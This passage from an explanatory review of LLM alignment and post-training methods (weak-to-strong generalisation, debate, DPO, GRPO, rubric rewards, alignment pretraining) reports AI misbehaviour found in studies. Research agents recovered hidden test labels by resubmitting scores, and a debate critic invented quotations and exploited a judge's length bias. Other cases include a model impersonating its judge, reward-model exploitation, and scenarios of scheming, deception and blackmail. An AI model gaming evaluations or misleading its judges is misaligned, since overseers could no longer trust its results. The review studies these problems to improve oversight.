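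Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators and the method of combining their labels to suit each one. Someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts when the dimensions conflict. Both proposals change the pipeline's design, either by adding information about users or by keeping judgements separate. An AI judge that perfectly predicted each person's choice would not help if training then merged those choices into one score.

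### Answers that people cannot judge

Any repair that depends on accurate labels needs a judge who can recognise the better answer. For a very long program or an unfamiliar proof, there may be no such person, and an AI judge weaker than the model it supervises can have the same difficulty. Researchers have tried using weak-to-strong generalisation to get more out of imperfect labels, and debate to help the judge produce better ones. Neither method is meant to deal with shallow training or conflicts of values.

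**Weak-to-strong generalisation** occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying it with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

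$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it learned from the labels of a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the recovery to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Reward models perform this same task, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

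The method works because the strong model already knows much about the task from pretraining, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though the training rewarded copying, but with longer training students often began to learn the errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best time would have raised the recovery by about 15 percentage points, but finding that time requires the correct labels. With unlimited data, simple training on the weak labels should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a recovery of zero.

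Later methods use the supervisor more selectively. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which weak labels to trust, trains the student only on those, and can then use the student as the next supervisor in a chain. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling them, on the view that criticism is easier.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the largest gain, which came from AI agents doing the research. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Their best result recovered 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. One of the agents' simpler methods, which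 recovered 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted patterns in the strong model's internal representations.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly became a way to choose methods. In some cases they worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

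Small models are also an imperfect stand-in for people. The strong students had been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, which included examples of performance at the level researchers hoped to elicit. A model more capable than any person would have no such examples, and its knowledge might be harder to elicit.

**Debate** gives the judge help from models as capable as the one being judged. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. A false answer should rest on a false step somewhere, and the opponent has an incentive to point it out. The judge then has to check that step instead of the whole answer.

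In their first test, a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal. Later experiments with language models often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped there, but it mostly helped less when the judge could see everything, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked.

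Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges with full information in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with showing the judge only the proposer's defence, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

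Critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose unfamiliar scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

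Human judges did improve, but they still scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Weighted votes among several judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

None of these experiments trained the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did, using the mathematics problems on which their model had learned to impersonate the judge. One model now played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

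$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = 45\%$$

of the gap. The starting point in this calculation is the model trained with AI feedback alone, not a weak supervisor, so the figure isn't comparable with the weak-to-strong results. The more useful finding is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. A developer with no answer key could therefore keep training without having to guess when to stop.

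The result depended on restricting the critic. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although extra rounds had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests, which involved no training.

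Mathematics also has definite answers that an honest debater can point to. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect in subjective fields. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns, and that in some cases an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

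## Which stages of the pipeline can be dropped?

Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation add steps to the standard pipeline. Other methods remove steps, and for every stage there is now at least one method that omits it. These methods usually move the omitted stage's work elsewhere, often into pretraining or an automatic check.

### The reward model and the reinforcement learning loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single supervised training stage can optimize the same objective as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it.

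Their derivation starts from the penalised objective of the reinforcement learning stage, with penalty strength $\beta$ and starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. For any reward $r$, one model maximises this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting model, $\pi^*$, maximizes the objective, because the objective for any model $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise.

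Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The last term is the same in both, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then puts the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the usual loss on the labeller's choice:

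$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no responses during training.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 100 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected response 100 times less likely. The logarithms of the ratios of current to starting probability are 4.61 and −4.61, and multiplying them by $\beta$ gives implied rewards of 0.46 and −0.46. The gap of 0.92 corresponds to a 72% probability that a labeller would choose the preferred response. The loss is 0.34, down from 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were 1. In a response of 100 tokens, a hundredfold change requires the probability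 of each token to change by only about 5%.

Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get larger updates. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The pair in the example now has a weight of 0.28, and a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin would have 0.72. When the researchers left out this weighting, training could wreck the model's writing.

In the DPO paper's tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges comparing the two models' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time.

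### When fresh responses matter

DPO in this form is an offline method that trains on a fixed set of responses. PPO is online, because the model keeps writing new responses and receiving scores for them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods generally reached a much higher peak performance at the same distance from the starting model, and that the usual explanations did not account for the gap. According to a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the same study found that offline training made models better at picking the preferred of two responses but worse at writing responses, and that using larger models did not close the gap.

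The DPO loss suggests how a model could have one of the two abilities without the other. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The model then ranks the pair well, but the lost probability has moved to other responses that nobody has judged.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the loss independently of whether the responses were fixed or fresh. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on chatbot users' requests, with a reward model picking the best and worst responses, and separately on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They also tried a setting between offline and online, in which they refreshed the model that writes the responses only once every several updates.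 GRPO in the table is a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 58.1% |

Using fresh responses made much more difference than the choice of algorithm. Online DPO matched or beat GRPO on these tests, though GRPO scored higher on another chat benchmark when GPT-4o was the judge. The size of the chat gains is less certain, because the two judges' scores for the same model differ by more than 20 points.

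A developer can therefore drop the reinforcement learning algorithm with little loss, but still needs feedback on new responses. Online DPO, the version of DPO that works best, generates these responses during training, so people cannot label them in advance. It needs a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check to score them, which the original DPO did not need.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

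*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without instruction tuning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers, and neither depended on how it reasoned. A program checked correctness by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models here because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

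The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). To know whether a response did better or worse than expected, PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO compares each response with others to the same question instead. The model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

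Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses. Suppose four of the 16 are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method can only use questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

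DeepSeek-V3-Base evidently did so often enough. Over 10,400 training steps, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. The responses grew much longer. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" hardly appeared until step 4,000. At $2 an hour per processor, the run cost about $202,000, excluding the training of the base model.

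People's contribution had shifted from demonstrations to questions with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek's reasoning set held about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Programming contests often keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write new ones, then selected those that distinguished people's correct submissions from faulty ones.

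### Why the released R1 put supervised data back

R1-Zero solved problems well but was a poor assistant. Its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. It also did badly at writing and general questions because its rewards covered only reasoning tasks. DeepSeek built R1, the model meant for users, in four stages.

DeepSeek first tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, using reasoning from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the output. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users find such reasoning more engaging. It also acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

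DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. It then went back to the base model and tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions, mostly from the model just trained with reinforcement learning, and the other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

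| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the first tuning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The supervised stages and the final round greatly improved R1's instruction following and its ratings from a judge, but barely improved its AIME score. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on some tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%), and the Chinese secondary-school olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%).

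DeepSeek suggests that demonstrations can hold back reasoning, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model. These results support that only weakly, because R1's training also used less than half as much computation as R1-Zero's, and the reward for consistent language slightly lowered coding performance when DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model.

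The third stage is the most informative about human annotation. Supervised tuning alone, on reasoning solutions generated by models, raised the base model's AIME score to 78.1%, as high as R1-Zero's. Demonstrations were still useful, but the people who checked and restyled them no longer had to solve the problems.

The final round also shows why DeepSeek could not extend reinforcement learning to every task. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek trained against that reward model for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. For tasks with no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data.

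### Problems that the model sets itself

R1-Zero still needed a large stock of problems with answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that need. The same model proposes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them, and the Python interpreter supplies the answers.

Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that Python produces. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. Before accepting a proposed task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

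The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar{s}$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task solved in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven out of eight gets 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely solves. The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers say the model could have started without it.

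Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model, trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from that version, Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8. Among models that started from the Coder version, the best one trained on curated problems scored 44.3. Self-made tasks can therefore compete with human-curated ones in these subjects, but they are not clearly better.

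### What the starting model already knows

The starting model mattered at least as much as the source of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, from 16.0 to 19.2, and 4.5 points from a method that used human-curated problems. Qwen's Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from Absolute Zero. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model began 3.6 points behind the general version and finished 0.7 points ahead, which suggests that its extra training on code helped it benefit more from the method.

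DeepSeek gives a similar account of R1-Zero. The pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so the model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic data, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have benefited indirectly from the human annotation used to tune other companies' models. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero check its work often, but the pretraining data probably already contained examples of this, so the habit may not have come from reinforcement learning alone.

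Neither method teaches a model how to treat people. The model gets the same reward for a correct program output whatever reasoning it wrote to reach it. The Llama version of Absolute Zero occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying enough to call for safety training.

### Rubrics in place of preference labels

For work that no program can mark, such as medical advice, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for reinforcement learning. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

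$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The prompt has $k$ criteria, $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer is correct, the score is an ordinary verifiable reward. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. If a medical question has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76.

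In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, though it is harder to see where the score comes from.

Models wrote each question's rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, after training on other HealthBench conversations.

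| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by supervised tuning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Models could write rubrics as useful as the physicians', but only when given a good reference answer. Much of the expertise came from these answers, and without them the score fell by about four points. Rubrics written for each prompt also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise.

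HealthBench probably overstates the method's benefit, because it scores responses by rubric, as the training did. On GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, the best rubric method improved on the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The GPQA Diamond gain is better evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

A model can still raise its score in ways that the rubric's author didn't intend. In the example above, a response that gets the essential point wrong but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. That is only 0.10 below a response that gets it right but omits something important. With 20 criteria, a model could do well by mentioning every symptom, warning and treatment that a rubric might include, whether or not they apply to the patient. Pitfall criteria can penalise this, but only if the rubric's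 author anticipated it.

The judge is a second weak point. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to impersonate its judge. The same trick could make a judge tick criteria that a response doesn't meet, although that model was not trained on a rubric.

Combining rubrics with automatic checks may help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions with correct answers, which checking only the answer would miss. Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar benefit when using a reward model instead of rubrics. Adding mathematics problems to the training improved the trained model's results on open-ended requests.

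### No separate tuning stage

All these methods begin with a base model trained on ordinary text. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead rewrites the pretraining data as instructions and answers, so that the model acquires knowledge and learns to respond to instructions at the same time.

The researchers collected about 21.5 million queries that people had typed into forums, search engines and chatbots. After filtering, a small model replaced the specific parts of the queries with labelled blanks, producing about 18 million templates, such as a request to compare one entity with another. A search system matched each web document to templates that could be filled in and answered from that document. Another small model then wrote the instruction and took at least 80% of the answer word for word from the document. A third model scored the pairs, and the researchers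 kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5.

The results still read like web text. The system turned a message-board argument about diabetes and flossing into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer that reproduced the original poster's spelling mistakes. But the results are much more varied than earlier instruction datasets. For one collection of documents, the researchers generated about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions.

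The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, giving each the same number of tokens from the same documents. On MixEval, a set of academic questions chosen to match human judgements of quality, the model trained on instruction pairs scored 31.7% and the one trained on the original documents scored 17.8%. When the training data came from a second, larger collection of documents, the scores were 33.0% and 24.0%. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the instruction-trained model's responses 73.6% of the time for the first collection and 63.6% for the second.

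The ordinary model in these comparisons had no instruction tuning, so it may have scored lower partly because base models usually answer questions poorly. The experiment does not show that the method beats pretraining followed by even a small round of tuning, which is the alternative a developer would actually be choosing between. However, the question-and-answer format doesn't explain the whole difference, because a model trained on another set of machine-made questions and answers from the larger collection scored 27.1%, six points lower.

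A drawback of the method is that the trained model nearly always gives long answers and assigns low probability to short ones. Patel and colleagues concede that a model trained with ordinary pretraining would probably predict text better.

*Mimir*, the small model that Schneider-Kamp and colleagues trained from random weights on instruction data, is a second example. They turned ordinary documents into exercises, such as repairing a corrupted passage or reordering shuffled paragraphs, and trained the model only on the responses. The final version averaged 77.8% on seven English benchmarks, slightly above the 77.1% of Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about five times its size. But Mimir also has an unusual architecture that runs the same layers several times for each token, and its data included large collections of academic tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The score is therefore weak evidence of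 how much dropping ordinary pretraining contributed.

Both projects relied on models that had themselves been through a tuning stage. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote the examples that trained the small models in *FineInstructions*, and Google's Gemma 4 wrote and audited data for *Mimir*.

| Method | What it removes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | The separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop | Preference pairs and, for the best results, scores for fresh responses |
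| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | Demonstrations and preference labels | Problems that a program can mark, and a base model that sometimes solves them |
| Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues | Demonstrations, preference labels and human-written problems | A program that can run and check the tasks, and a base model strong in code |
| Rubrics as rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | Preference labels | Prompts, criteria, an AI judge and, for the best model-written criteria, reference answers |
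| FineInstructions, Patel and colleagues | The separate tuning stage | Real users' queries, human-written documents and an already tuned model to help convert them |

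## Can alignment begin before instruction tuning?

*FineInstructions* moved the question-and-answer format into pretraining. Other projects have tried to teach good behaviour at that stage too. They start from the idea that a base model already has expectations about how an AI assistant behaves, and that later training builds on them.

### What a base model expects of an assistant

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, including film plots in which computers turn on their makers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what such a character would do, based partly on this writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant.

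In simplified form, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is an average over the characters $c$ that might be speaking:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a prompt gives a model a 60% chance of acting as a dutiful assistant and a 40% chance of acting as a scheming machine. If the assistant would deceive its developers 5% of the time and the schemer 90% of the time, the model deceives them 39% of the time. If the chances were 95% and 5%, it would deceive them about 9% of the time. Tuning can shift these chances, but so can the pretraining text. If stories about scheming machines make models scheme, researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

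### Marking and rewriting harmful text

The first experiments dealt with harmful text in general, not text about AI. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch. In their best method, an automatic classifier scored every sentence of the training data for toxicity, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to write both kinds of sentence and to associate each with its marker. When the researchers started its text with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Deleting the worst-scoring documents was the next best method, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

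Introducing the markers early in training worked better than introducing them late. On a second task, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in roughly the last tenth. However, the models that started earlier also saw more marked text, so the advantage may come from the amount of marked text and not the timing.

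*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and had a Llama model rewrite the harmful text itself to explain the dangers or the history behind it. The worst passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then short educational texts on why the request was wrong.

Right after instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models complied with few harmful requests, regardless of how they were pretrained. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them further on school mathematics, as a customer might. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this further training.

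| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers used to steer generation | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because it had never learned to recognise harm. The warning markers in the last row are tokens inserted into harmful passages. As the model writes, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to a marker. Adding the markers only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

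*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that starting at the beginning is not always best. With ordinary generation, the safest base models trained only on safe text at first, and the rewritten text and refusals were added after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The search procedure worked best when the markers were included from the start.

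### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea about expectations directly by varying what the training data contains about AI. The researchers compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AI behaviour, which made up about 1% of the data.

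The test consists of 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. For each article question, other models wrote thousands of news reports, research papers and plot summaries in which an AI faces a similar choice. The textbook questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

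| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% could partly reflect poor understanding. But poor understanding can't explain why removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, so that drop is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. Adding good examples still helped much more than removing bad ones.

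The researchers then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a system prompt (a standing instruction) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions. The rate was 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI, and 21% for the one whose pretraining included documents about misaligned AI. The fact that the last model did better than the ordinary one doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy what their training data says about AI. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

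### Adding the documents late

The method would be much easier to use if it worked on an existing base model, so the researchers tried adding the aligned documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of base model training, or only in a short extra stage at the end. Both versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the full run.

| When the documents were added | Base model | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, with system prompt |
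|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Final 1% only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding the documents only at the end worked almost as well after tuning as including them throughout. A developer can therefore revise them without repeating pretraining, which would cost about $35,000 even for these small models. Documents about misaligned AI, when added late, raised the base model's misalignment rate to as much as 74%, and the rate was still about 43% after tuning with the system prompt.

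The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Their effect on behaviour lasted through further training on code and multiple-choice questions, with no sign of the reversion to pretraining behaviour that Ji and colleagues had found. But they did not protect the models against harmful training. After tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions.

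### What the multiple-choice test cannot show

Choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, and less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. A capable model can therefore easily identify the right answers, and a good score may show only that a model can identify the answer people expect.

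The training documents also resembled the test. Even the textbook questions covered the same dangers, such as deception and power-seeking. Training instead on general fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, gave much worse results.

The 34% for the ordinary model may also be a weak baseline. With the same system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 scored 8% and 13% without training on any of these documents. The researchers tuned their own models on OLMo 3's instruction data, so much of the gap probably comes from OLMo 3's stronger base model. Documents about aligned AI might add less to a base model that already handles such questions well.

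OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a harder test, which used the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

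On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the copies trained on either set of documents did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, and on most tests it made little difference which set was used. The copy trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it will cheat, the three copies did equally well on average.

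One explanation OpenAI offers is that any documents about alignment make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. That would undercut the idea that the documents give the model a character to imitate. But this evidence comes from one set of documents, written to match one test. Other researchers have written documents about a particular value, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), or about the developer's specification, as in Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

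### Reasoning about harm during midtraining
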